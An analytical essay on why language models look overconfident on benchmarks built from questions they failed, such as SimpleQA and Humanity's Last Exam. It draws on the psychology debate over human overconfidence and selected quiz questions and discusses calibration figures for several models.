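Haas and colleagues removed most of SimpleQA's questions for reasons unrelated to wrong answers when they made SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question version. They removed 1,231 questions that shared a source with another and 431 that closely resembled another. SimpleQA had contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers dropped 809 more because the publishers of the source pages restrict how AI companies may use their sites, and 637 to balance the topics and types of answer.

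Haas and colleagues compared the reference answers to the remaining 1,218 questions with the original sources and with the output of models that could search the web. They removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, and corrected others where they could. They removed another 44 because the sources didn't support the reference number to within 5%.

These 145 questions are 12% of the 1,218, four times the share of faulty questions that Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA. A higher share is expected, because Haas and colleagues had already favoured questions that models got wrong. They also applied a different test, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

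They then changed how numerical answers are marked. The original instructions required a match to the last significant figure, so a reasonable approximation can be marked wrong, just as a correct answer can be when the key is wrong. The new reference answers give a range. For the longitude of Lilongwe, Malawi, any value from 33.7586 to 33.8022 is now correct.

Haas and colleagues measured how each step changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score, which combines its accuracy on all the questions with its accuracy on those it attempted. Checking the answers and adding the ranges raised the score from 54.0 to 58.4. Filtering out 73 easy questions then lowered it to 55.6, undoing almost two thirds of the gain.

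This last filter would have kept nearly all the wrong answer keys that the cleaning had missed, but it removed too few questions to raise their share much. If 2% of the 1,073 questions still had wrong keys, the share would have risen only to 2.1%. Haas and colleagues also reviewed the final 1,000 by hand and corrected reference dates that were too specific or not specific enough for the question.

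## The earlier dispute over selected questions and human overconfidence

Psychologists encountered the same problem when studying people. From the 1970s they gave volunteers general-knowledge questions, asked how sure they were of each answer, and usually found that confidence exceeded accuracy. Many attributed this to human reasoning, but in the 1980s and 1990s others attributed it to the questions, because the test writers had picked hard and surprising ones.

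### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

In the standard experiment, a volunteer chooses between two answers and then states their confidence, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. One question is whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more people. Most people pick Islamabad, the capital, but Hyderabad is much larger.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published some of the best-known results in 1977. In *Overconfidence*, Plous describes two of their experiments. In one, people judged where children's drawings came from and were right 53% of the time, but their mean confidence was 68%. In the other, they predicted how stocks would move and were right 47% of the time, with a mean confidence of 65%.

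Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people were overconfident on questions they got right less than about 75% of the time and underconfident on easier ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Some of the effect is arithmetic, because low accuracy by itself raises measured overconfidence. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, call the effect "hardly surprising" for this reason, even though they defend the view that people really are overconfident.

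### A cue that works for cities and fails on a quiz

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that people judge the reliability of their knowledge well if the questions are a fair sample of what they learned about.

Gigerenzer and colleagues' main example is the question of which German city has more inhabitants, Heidelberg or Bonn. A person who remembers both populations can answer at once with full confidence. Anyone else has to rely on a cue, a fact that tends to go with size. One cue is whether a city has a football team in the top German league. Gigerenzer and colleagues checked all the pairs of large West German cities in which only one had a team in 1988/89, and the city with the team was larger in 91% of them.

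According to the theory, people try their cues in order of reliability and stop at the first one that separates the two cities. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a team, so the football cue doesn't help. The person might next consider whether either city is a state capital or has a short licence-plate code, and eventually recall that Bonn was the national capital. That cue determines both the answer and the person's confidence, which equals the share of cases in which they have found the cue to be right. If no cue works, the person guesses and reports 50% confidence.

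Someone who has learned the football cue correctly will therefore say 91% and be right 91% of the time across all the pairs where it applies. But suppose a quiz writer takes 100 such pairs and keeps all 9 in which the cue misleads but only 21 of the other 91. The same person now gets 21 of 30 questions right, or 70%, and looks 21 points overconfident. Choosing questions this way has the same effect as filtering for errors, although the writer may never have tested a question on anyone.

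Quiz writers may favor misleading questions without meaning to mislead anyone. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that someone writing a general-knowledge test is likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, but unlikely to ask the same about Berlin and Rome.

### The city-size experiment

To test the theory on questions that nobody had hand-picked, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz about all 300 possible pairs. The same students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. A second experiment used 97 new students and a new random draw of 21 cities.

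| Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, selected general knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
| First experiment, random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| Second experiment, selected general knowledge | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 points |
| Second experiment, random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 points |

In the first experiment, accuracy was 19 points lower on the selected questions, but confidence was only 4 points lower. Average overconfidence on the random pairs was close to zero because underconfidence at the lower confidence levels offset overconfidence at the top, where answers given with 100% confidence were right 91% of the time. In the second experiment, students who could use the whole scale from 0% to 100% were 3.7 points overconfident on the random pairs, about three standard errors above zero, so a small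 bias probably remained.

The two sets also differed in subject. To check whether this mattered, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 of the 300 city pairs that were as hard for the students as the 50 general-knowledge questions. The students were about as overconfident on this subset as on general knowledge. The comparison reused their original answers and confidence ratings, so only the choice of questions had changed.

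The students also estimated how many questions they had got right in each block of 50. On the general-knowledge questions, where their confidence in single answers was far too high, these estimates were only about one question too low. On the random city pairs, the estimates were about nine too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues compare the students to a wine taster who can be fairly sure of each wine and still expect to get several wrong over the years, because a friend sometimes tests him with an untypical bottle.

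After the second experiment, the researchers interviewed students who had given many answers with 100% confidence but estimated that fewer than 100% of those were right. Most explained that they had been certain each time but knew that some answers would be wrong and could not tell which. Warning students in the first experiment that people tend to be overconfident did not lower their confidence. The interviewed students knew roughly how low their accuracy was but could not apply that knowledge to single questions. Humanity's Last Exam expects a calibrated model to apply it.

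### Selection or difficulty

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the random city pairs were easier than the general-knowledge questions. Students got 72% of the city pairs right and 53% of the general-knowledge questions, so the hard-easy effect alone could explain why overconfidence disappeared. The 50 matched city pairs don't rule this out, because picking them made the set both selected and hard.

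Griffin and Tversky ran their own test with random pairs of American states. According to Brenner and colleagues, participants asked which state had the larger population were 75% confident on average and 68% accurate, so they were overconfident by 7 points. Griffin and Tversky also found overconfidence about voting rates and education levels, where accuracy was close to 50%. These two results are weaker evidence of a bias because, on a confidence scale that starts at 50%, a person with 51% accuracy can be at most 1 point underconfident but as much as 49 points overconfident.

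Tversky's research report *Decision Under Conflict* (1992) summarises the explanation that he and Griffin preferred. People focus on the strength of evidence and neglect its weight, as when someone reading a reference letter notices how warm it is but not how credible its writer is. They are therefore overconfident when strong evidence has little weight and underconfident when weak evidence has great weight. On this view, a vivid impression of a state could make people confident about its voting rate even if the impression has little to do with voting.

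Brenner and colleagues also summarized 25 data sets that Peter Juslin and two co-workers had collected, all with randomly sampled questions. On average, confidence matched accuracy. But people were overconfident in all five sets with accuracy of 65% or less (by 7 points on average) and underconfident in all four sets with accuracy above 78% (by 5 points on average). Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted that random sampling would remove both overconfidence and the hard-easy effect, but the hard-easy effect remained in these data.

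Difficulty couldn't explain all the results. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, in which people answered general-knowledge questions and predicted the winners of basketball games. The predictions were harder, but people were more overconfident about the general-knowledge questions. The games hadn't taken place yet, so nobody could have picked them for their surprising results.

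In their own experiment, Brenner and colleagues tested a related claim by Gigerenzer, that overconfidence disappears when people judge frequencies instead of single cases. They gave 39 Stanford students a short personality profile, such as extrovert, intuitive and decisive. Some predicted how one randomly chosen student with that profile had answered questions such as "Do you enjoy gambling?" Others estimated what percentage of all students with the profile had given each answer. The two groups' judgements were nearly the same. Mean confidence was 72.1% and accuracy was 59.6%, so overconfidence was 12.5 points. Overconfidence was 20 points when the researchers repeated the study with 86 people in Tel Aviv.

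In both places, people relied heavily on which answer seemed typical of the profile. They would have done better to ignore the profile and use their own estimates of how common each answer was among students in general. This is good evidence of a fault in reasoning, but it does not test random sampling, because the researchers chose the questions to cover a wide range of activities and attitudes.

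### A comparison of 130 sets of questions

By the end of the 1990s there were enough studies to separate the effect of selection from that of difficulty. In 1994 Juslin had reported that overconfidence was close to zero on random samples, but accuracy on those samples was between 70% and 80%, so Griffin and Tversky's objection applied to his result. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, therefore gathered every data set they could find that used two-choice general-knowledge questions. They classified a set as representative only if the study had named a class of objects, such as all the world's countries, and sampled from it at random, and classified the rest as selected.

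| | Selected sets (95) | Representative sets (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Average size of the gap, ignoring its sign | 10 points | 3 points |

Confidence was the same in both groups, but accuracy was 8 points lower in the selected one. The theory of Gigerenzer and colleagues predicts this, because a person's confidence depends on how well a cue works in general and doesn't fall when a question writer favours questions where the cue fails.

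To control for difficulty, Juslin and colleagues compared the 12 representative sets with accuracy below 70% to the 29 selected sets with exactly the same accuracy, an average of 65% in both groups. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected sets and 5 points on the representative ones, each plus or minus 2 points. Difficulty therefore can't account for the whole difference between selected and random questions, though some overconfidence on hard questions remained even without selection.

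The comparison has weaknesses. The studies had different topics and volunteers, and 17 of the 35 representative sets came from the researchers' own laboratory. The researchers also counted question sets as selected if a study didn't describe its sampling, so some of those sets may have been close to random. That would make the effect of selection look smaller than it is.

### Random error in stated confidence

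Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, offered another explanation that requires neither trick questions nor faulty reasoning. Two lines of research had produced contradictory results. People looked underconfident when psychologists grouped judgements by the true probability of an event, but overconfident when they grouped answers by stated confidence. Erev and colleagues showed that both patterns can appear if people's underlying judgements are calibrated and the numbers they state contain random error.

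Suppose, for example, that a person answers equal numbers of questions on which their chance of being right is 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. They sense each chance correctly, but the number they state is 10 points too high half the time and 10 points too low the other half.

| Stated confidence | Underlying chance of being right | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% | −10 points |
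| 60% | 70% | 70% | −10 points |
| 70% | 60% or 80% | 70% | 0 |
| 80% | 70% or 90% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 80% | 80% | 10 points |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 10 points |

Noise has raised the stated confidence of most answers at the top of the scale, so their accuracy is closer to the average than their confidence is. This is called regression towards the mean. Noise accounts for the entire expected calibration error of 5 points here.

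Brenner and colleagues replied that mean confidence minus overall accuracy doesn't depend on how the answers are grouped. The example supports this, since mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%. Harvey (1997) similarly complained that those who attribute overconfidence to regression seem to mean something different by "overconfidence" from what psychologists had set out to explain. Error that is as often too high as too low can distort a calibration plot, but it can't by itself produce the 14 points of overconfidence in Konstanz.

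Error in stating confidence can contribute to the hard-easy effect because the scale runs only from 50% to 100%. A person who is guessing can err only toward too much confidence, and one who is certain can err only toward too little. Juslin and colleagues estimated the size of this error from their own data. An error of that size would produce about 6 points of overconfidence on questions with 50% accuracy, and 6 points of underconfidence on questions that everyone gets right. At 65% accuracy it would produce about 3 points of overconfidence, more than half of the overconfidence that remained on the hard representative sets.

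Luck in the choice of questions has a similar effect. Suppose a person states 75% confidence in every answer and would be right on 75% of all possible questions about rivers and 75% of those about mountains. If they score 70% on rivers and 80% on mountains in a short test, rivers will look hard and the person overconfident about them, while mountains will look easy and the person underconfident. Difficulty and overconfidence are both calculated from the same measured accuracy, so a score that is too low by chance raises both.

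Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, used some of the questions on each topic to measure its difficulty and others to measure overconfidence, so that the same lucky or unlucky draw of questions could not affect both measurements. In three experiments, overconfidence differed from topic to topic but did not depend on difficulty.

Juslin and colleagues applied the same method to their laboratory's data and also corrected for error at the ends of the scale. Before the corrections, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. Afterwards it rose by 2.0 points, plus or minus 2.7. They concluded that little of the hard-easy effect was left, but the margin is wide enough to allow either no effect or one almost three quarters of the original size. They also caution that errors may build up when one correction follows another.

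In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) mathematically derived the conditions for the effect and concluded that nearly any kind of judge will show it. Finding more overconfidence on harder questions is therefore poor evidence for any one explanation.

### Where overconfidence remains

Measured overconfidence depended heavily on the form of the question. Klayman and colleagues found little general overconfidence on two-choice questions but a lot when people gave a range they were, say, 90% sure contained the right number. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues later had people spread probability over the possible values of an uncertain quantity. People captured its natural variation fairly well but did not spread the probability widely enough to allow for their own ignorance.

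*Known Unknowns* (2015), a study of two-choice trivia questions, suggests that people's reasoning also contributes to their overconfidence. It reports that people who listed what they didn't know before stating a confidence became much less overconfident, and that their confidence fell mainly in the subjects where it had been too high. If the choice of questions had been the only problem, there would be little reason to expect the exercise to help in just those subjects.

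Both sides were partly right. Selection explains much of the overconfidence on two-choice general-knowledge questions, where the average falls from 9 points to 1 when researchers draw the questions at random. It explains less on hard subjects, such as state populations, and it can't explain why the ranges people give as estimates are too narrow even when the questions aren't selected. We can't use these human figures to estimate the size of the selection effect on SimpleQA or the exact-match part of Humanity's Last Exam, because both require free answers, so accuracy has no 50% floor from guessing.

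Gigerenzer and colleagues introduced a test that separates the explanations by first naming a class of objects and then drawing questions from it at random. Any overconfidence that disappears on the random sample came from how the questions were selected. Any that remains comes from the person's judgement or from noise in their stated confidence, and asking the same person again can help to tell these apart.

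Brenner and colleagues object that it is unclear which class of questions makes up a meaningful field of knowledge. The choice does affect the result. Students in Konstanz, most of whom had grown up in the surrounding state, were familiar with large West German cities, and their overconfidence might have been different on a random draw of villages. A random sample therefore measures overconfidence only for the class it came from, and the researcher still has to argue that this class resembles the questions people face.

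## Language models compared on selected, hard and ordinary questions

Psychologists could eventually compare selected questions with random ones of the same difficulty. For language models, the best-known calibration errors come from question sets that are both selected and hard, and the most extreme come from Humanity's Last Exam. TruthfulQA's main results are truthfulness scores, so they provide little information about confidence. Calculations and examples without a named source are original.

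### How closely the exam's errors follow accuracy

When they released the exam, Phan and colleagues reported RMS calibration errors from 73% to 89%. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini answered only the text questions.

| Model | Accuracy | 100% minus accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 97.3% | 89% |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | 97.0% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 95.9% | 84% |
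| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 95.4% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | 93.4% | 82% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 92.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 73% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 86.6% | 80% |

A model that stated 100% confidence on every question would have a calibration error of about 100% minus its accuracy. The eight errors are 7 to 19 points lower than that, and 10 points lower on average. The errors therefore came from the models expressing little doubt despite their low accuracy.

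The figures also imply that GPT-4o's mean confidence was above 75% and at most 92%. The upper limit holds because the RMS error can't be smaller than mean confidence minus accuracy. For the lower limit, squaring a gap of less than 100 points makes it smaller, so the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy was at least the average squared gap, which is 0.89², or 79 points. GPT-4o got so few answers right that nearly all of that gap must be overconfidence.

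The models may not have stated some of this confidence, because the marking prompt records 100% when a response contains no score. This rule has little effect on the mean for a very confident model. If a tenth of the responses lacked a score, the rule would raise the mean from 88% to 89% for a model that averaged 88% on the rest, but from 40% to 46% for one that averaged 40%.

Newer models have much lower calibration errors. Scale Labs' leaderboard for Phan and colleagues' exam gives accuracy and calibration error for 53 models. The correlation between the two is −0.83, and in a linear fit, calibration error falls by almost exactly one point for each additional point of accuracy. Differences in accuracy therefore account for most of the differences in calibration error on this leaderboard.

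The correlation between accuracy and calibration error is weaker among stronger models, at −0.51 for the 24 with accuracy above 15%. One model gets 46.50% of the questions right and has a calibration error of 20%. Another, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, gets 46.44% right and has an error of 51%, according to a May 2026 list of results on Phan and colleagues' exam. Two weaker models, with accuracies of 20.3% and 21.6%, have errors of 34% and 72%, respectively.

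The two models in each pair answered the same questions with about equal accuracy, so the difference between their calibration errors must come from the confidence they stated. A model can evidently score near 46% on the exam without having a calibration error of 50 percentage points.

Later versions of the exam may not be comparable with this one. In September 2026, the organisers released a version of HLE-Rolling with corrected questions and harder replacements for some easy ones. Those replacements will raise measured overconfidence again if confidence falls less than accuracy.

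### SimpleQA with and without answer options

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested six models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, first with only the question and then with four answer choices in random order. The choices were the right answer and three plausible wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini had written.

| Model | Accuracy, question only | ECE, question only | Accuracy, with options | ECE, with options |
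|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 45.0 points | 73.4% | 3.7 points |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4% | 61.2 points | 65.4% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 75.0 points | 47.4% | 32.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 79.9 points | 44.6% | 36.7 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 79.9 points | 45.6% | 36.7 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 81.0 points | 44.0% | 36.1 points |

Adding accuracy and ECE gives the highest mean confidence that a model can have had. If a model is overconfident in every bin, the sum is its exact mean confidence. Without options, the sums run from 80% to 86%, although the best model was right seven times as often as the worst. With options, they run from 77% to 82%, although every model's accuracy had risen by 38 to 45 points. (If the ECE for the first condition leaves out questions that a model declined, those sums are a few points higher.)

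Most likely, the models stated about 80% confidence regardless of the questions or the format. GPT-4o was almost calibrated when given answer options because its accuracy rose to near its stated confidence.

This comparison holds the selected questions fixed, and the calibration error still falls from 45 points to 4. But it doesn't show how GPT-4o would do on unselected questions. With options, a model can score 25% by guessing, and it can recognize a name it would not have produced unaided. The trainers also filtered the questions using free-form answers, so a question hard enough to pass that filter may be easy when the right answer is among the options.

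### Difficulty without selection

The hard-easy effect in people suggests that low accuracy alone might make a language model look overconfident, even without trick questions. Michael and colleagues tested this with LifeEval, a set of 808 questions whose difficulty they could set exactly.

Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the person's age at death, then gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A sensible prediction for a man who has reached 80 will almost certainly be within 20 years, but one based only on a person's sex will probably be off by more than a year.

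Michael and colleagues scored each guess by its probability of being right, which they calculated from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess of age $k$ and a margin of $r$ years, the probability is

$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that such a person lives to age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age. The researchers kept no question because a model had failed it. Nor could a lucky or unlucky set of outcomes distort the scores, as it can in an ordinary test.

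The models still showed a strong hard-easy effect. With a margin of one year, their average stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The true probability therefore rose by 82 percentage points, while confidence rose by only 46. Linear interpolation puts perfect calibration at about 66%, so the models would be overconfident on questions with a lower true probability and underconfident on those with a higher one.

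Random error in the stated numbers could push confidence up near the bottom of the scale, as it can in people. But to turn 9.6% into 34.2%, the error would need a standard deviation of around 70 points. It is much more plausible that some models barely adjusted their confidence, and the results for individual models confirm this:

| | Mean confidence | Mean probability of being right | ECE | Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty |
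|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 3.7 points | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 15.0 points | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 57.2% | 54.4% | 3.1 points | 0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 79.8% | 53.0% | 26.7 points | 1.00 |

Difficulty is 100% minus the score of the best possible guess. A value of 1 in the last column means confidence didn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% confidence whether the margin was one year or twenty, and its overconfidence was due entirely to the model itself.

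DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its confidence almost perfectly on LifeEval, but its calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam was 73%. Much of the difference may come from what the model has to judge. On LifeEval, it has to estimate uncertainty about the world, which it can do if it remembers roughly how ages at death are distributed. On Humanity's Last Exam, it has to judge whether its own answer is right, and it has no comparable distribution to use.

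Across all their question sets, Michael and colleagues found a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, but this 9-point gap depends on the mix of questions. After cleaning, 1,790 of the 6,298 questions came from HaluEval, in which the model judges a supplied answer. HaluEval's makers deliberately made half of those answers false. Every model except the smallest was underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from a college-admission test. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include chat models and the first widely used reasoning models.

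### Standard and hard tasks

A newer comparison covers more subjects but defines difficulty less cleanly. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks from eight fields, including coding, mathematics and understanding people. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10. It also rated other things, such as the effort the task had taken and its ability to do it.

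The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank on the standard tasks as models got larger, but it stayed large on the hard tasks even for the largest models.

The standard tasks all come from BIG-Bench, a broad collection of language-model tests, while the hard ones come from other benchmarks that challenge leading models, including mathematics and science questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Some of the hard questions had therefore been selected because models had answered them incorrectly, and this selection could explain some of the extra overconfidence on hard tasks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also had to rescale the confidence ratings from 1 to 10, which aren't probabilities, before comparing them with accuracy, so the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy are rough.

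### The objection that a model should see a hard question coming

Phan and colleagues argue that the filter does not explain overconfidence on the exam, because a calibrated model should lower its confidence on hard questions. If it does, a set full of hard questions will not worsen its measured calibration.

Many of the exam's questions support them, because these questions are obviously hard. One asks for the number of "natural cotransformations" between two objects from a highly abstract branch of mathematics. Another asks for every closed syllable in a verse of a psalm, according to the latest research on how medieval scholars pronounced biblical Hebrew. A model that states 90% confidence on such questions and is nearly always wrong has failed to detect obvious difficulty.

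LifeEval shows that some models overlook visible difficulty. Others can use it when prompted. In another experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models decline hard questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question, and 32.2% of the questions it chose to answer when it could decline. When the prompt told it to first consider how much effort the question would take, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 39.4%. Gemini 3.0 Flash hardly changed, going from 52.4% to 53.0%.

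The argument fails for questions that look ordinary but are misleading. *Mind the Confidence Gap* gives the example of a SimpleQA question about who received the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award. A model wrongly answered Geoffrey Hinton, with 93% confidence. Hinton is a plausible guess because the award is named after a pioneer of neural networks and he is the most famous living researcher in that field. The question's wording gives no sign that it is harder than other questions about awards.

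A model's rating of its own effort is a poor warning of error here too, because a model can retrieve a wrong name as quickly as a right one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that effort ratings were usually the best predictor of failure on tasks that need reasoning, but ratings of confidence and ability predicted failure better on tasks that mainly need recall.

To see how far each side is right, suppose a model faces 1,000 candidate questions. On each of the 200 that look hard, it states 30% confidence and has a 30% chance of being right. On each of the 800 that look ordinary, it states 90% confidence. It always gets 720 of these right and the other 80 wrong. The model is calibrated on both kinds, and its mean confidence and accuracy across all 1,000 questions are both 78%.

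Keeping only the questions the model gets wrong on one attempt leaves about 140 of the hard-looking questions and all 80 of the misleading ones. On a fresh attempt, accuracy is 19%. Mean confidence falls from 78% to 52%, because the model gives lower confidence on the hard-looking questions and is still calibrated on them. If its confidence had stayed at 78%, it would be 59 points overconfident. Lower confidence on the hard-looking questions reduces this to 33 points, all of which comes from the misleading questions. The model can't reduce it further because those questions look like the 720 it gets right.

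Models also fail some questions that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions simple enough that a failure would be surprising. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly in a single attempt, but they are less reliable over repeated attempts and close variants. Most of the remaining errors involve visual perception, where extra reasoning helps much less than it does with text. The study doesn't measure confidence, but a model that based its confidence on how simple these questions look would state nearly 100% on the ones it fails.

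### Whether selection alone could produce the exam's figures

The numbers of submitted and surviving questions allow a rough test. Suppose a filter discards a share $d$ of the candidates, and a model gets a share $a$ of the kept ones right. Even if it was right on every discarded question, its accuracy on the whole pool can't have been higher than

$$d + (1-d)\,a.$$

For Humanity's Last Exam, about 13,000 questions survived from over 70,000 attempts, so $d$ is about 81%. GPT-4o's $a$ is 2.7%, which makes the ceiling 82%.

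GPT-4o's recorded confidence on the finished exam averaged at least 75%. Its confidence was presumably no lower on the rejected attempts, since those include the questions it found easy. If GPT-4o was calibrated over all the attempts, it must have been right on at least 75% of them, which would require it to be right on about nine in ten of the rejected attempts.

This is hard to believe, because any of up to six models could have caused a rejection, and GPT-4o has the lowest score of the four filter models in the release table. If GPT-4o was right in half the rejected attempts, its accuracy over all attempts was about 41%, and it was more than 30 points overconfident before any selection. Resubmissions strengthen this argument, because they mean the filter discarded less than 81% of separate questions, but missing scores recorded as 100% weaken it, because they would raise the recorded average.

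On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's mean confidence was probably near 80% and its accuracy was 35%. By the same formula, the trainers would have had to discard at least (0.80 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or 69%, of the questions they wrote to bring a calibrated model's accuracy down that far. That minimum assumes GPT-4o answered every discarded question correctly. A count of the discarded questions would therefore be a useful check.

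### Two measures of confidence on the same questions

SimpleQA offers another test. Wei and colleagues measured confidence in two ways on the same questions, so any filtering of the questions had the same chance to affect both measures.

Every model's stated confidence was too high, but the frequency of o1-preview's answers roughly matched their accuracy. On both measures, accuracy rose with confidence, and GPT-4o and o1-preview were better calibrated than their smaller versions.

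When o1-preview was asked the same question repeatedly, how often it gave an answer matched how likely that answer was to be correct. Its stated confidence did not reflect this, so its overconfidence was not an inevitable result of the questions. A user could have got a better estimate of whether an answer was correct by repeating the question than by asking the model for its confidence.

The result is weaker evidence about how o1-preview would do on unselected questions. Its stated confidence could have been calibrated on all the trainers' questions and still look too high on the selected ones, if it failed to separate hard questions from easy ones. Answer frequency could avoid this by separating them well. In that case, the overconfidence would result from the filter combined with the model's failure to reflect difficulty in its stated confidence. Alternatively, o1-preview may state too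 high a confidence on all questions. The SimpleQA plots are consistent with both explanations, and the filter is not the sole cause in either.

Two details of the method also favour answer frequency. Wei and colleagues grouped answers by matching their text, so "Sugeno" and "Michio Sugeno" could count as different answers, which lowers the frequency of the top answer and makes the model look less confident. They also marked only the most frequent of the 100 answers, which is often more accurate than a single attempt. If a typical single attempt is right 40% of the time and the most frequent answer 45% of the time, 5 points of the difference between the plots come from the marking.

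A model's stated confidence isn't always worse calibrated than the probabilities it assigns to its words. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that Tian and co-workers found in 2023 that stated confidence was often better calibrated for models trained on human feedback. Michael and colleagues found it about as good or slightly better for GPT-4o and two Llama models. They warn that their comparison is biased, because once a model has named its answer while reasoning, the probability of repeating it is close to 100%.

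### Whether a model should allow for a selected test

A language model could lower its confidence when it is likely to face trick questions, as a quiz contestant might. Suppose a filter keeps every question the model gets wrong and a tenth of those it gets right. If the model would normally be right on 90% of similar questions, it has a 47% chance of being right on one that passed the filter. Given the information that a question was filtered this way, the model should report 47% confidence.

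A model that also stated 47% confidence on ordinary questions, where it is right 90% of the time, would be 43 points underconfident. Lowering its confidence helps only if the model can tell selected questions from ordinary ones, and the exam's prompt doesn't mention any selection. If one in ten questions that look like these comes from a filtered benchmark and the model can't tell which, its calibrated confidence is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 47%, or about 86%, which is only 4 points lower than if every question were ordinary.

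A model therefore shouldn't be expected to make the full correction unprompted, and one that does may have learned to recognise the benchmark. If a developer trained a model to state low confidence on prompts that resembled the benchmark's, its calibration error there would fall sharply, but its confidence on other questions could be as poorly calibrated as before. The 31-point gap between the two models with 46% accuracy could reflect one model's better estimates of its own accuracy or its better recognition of the benchmark, and benchmark scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

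A researcher could tell the model about the filter and see whether its confidence falls by the right amount. Psychologists gave students in Konstanz such a warning, and it had no effect on the students' confidence.

### What else differs between the question sets

None of these comparisons changes the selection and leaves everything else alone:

| Comparison | What differs besides the selection |
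|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam and LifeEval | subject, difficulty, error formula, and whether the uncertainty is about the world or the model's own knowledge |
| SimpleQA with and without options | nothing in the selection itself, but the chance of guessing right and the hints in the options |
| Standard and hard tasks | source, subject and answer format |
| Stated confidence and answer frequency | nothing in the questions, but the number of attempts and the answer marked |

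Calibration varies by subject even within one benchmark. In Chhikara's results for GPT-4o without answer options, ECE is 35 points on SimpleQA questions about places and 53 on those about numbers. If a filtered set happened to contain a larger share of questions about numbers, measured calibration would be worse for that reason alone.

Faulty reference answers add to the errors on selected sets. Correcting the faulty answers in Humanity's Last Exam lowered newer models' calibration errors by 7 to 10 points. Nobody has made an equivalent correction for the release figures.

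Unfiltered sets can lose questions in other ways. Michael and colleagues kept only questions on which all eleven models gave a readable response, which reduced the logic problems from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe". If models hedge mostly when they are likely to be wrong, dropping these responses removes some of the answers in which they judged their own uncertainty best.

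The largest difference between the question sets is difficulty. The selected sets are nearly always harder, so a model that states 80% confidence on every question will look worst on them whether or not they were filtered. To separate the effect of filtering from that of difficulty, a researcher could draw questions at random from a named source and use one set of the model's attempts to find a subset as hard for it as the filtered benchmark. Fresh attempts on both would then show whether the model is more overconfident on the benchmark.

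## What these figures say about typical use

A high calibration error on a filtered benchmark applies to one model on one set of questions, but readers often extend it to the chatbot they use. Some of their conclusions hold despite the filtering, while others would be wrong even if the questions had not been filtered.

### Conclusions that hold

The safest conclusion is that a model makes confident errors and that question writers can find them. One example establishes this if the answer key is right, no matter how many questions the writers discarded first. For example, a model wrongly named Geoffrey Hinton as the 2010 winner of the Frank Rosenblatt Award with 93% confidence.

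Selecting on failure is an advantage when developers use such errors as a list of problems to fix. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error and checked whether the new model repeated it.

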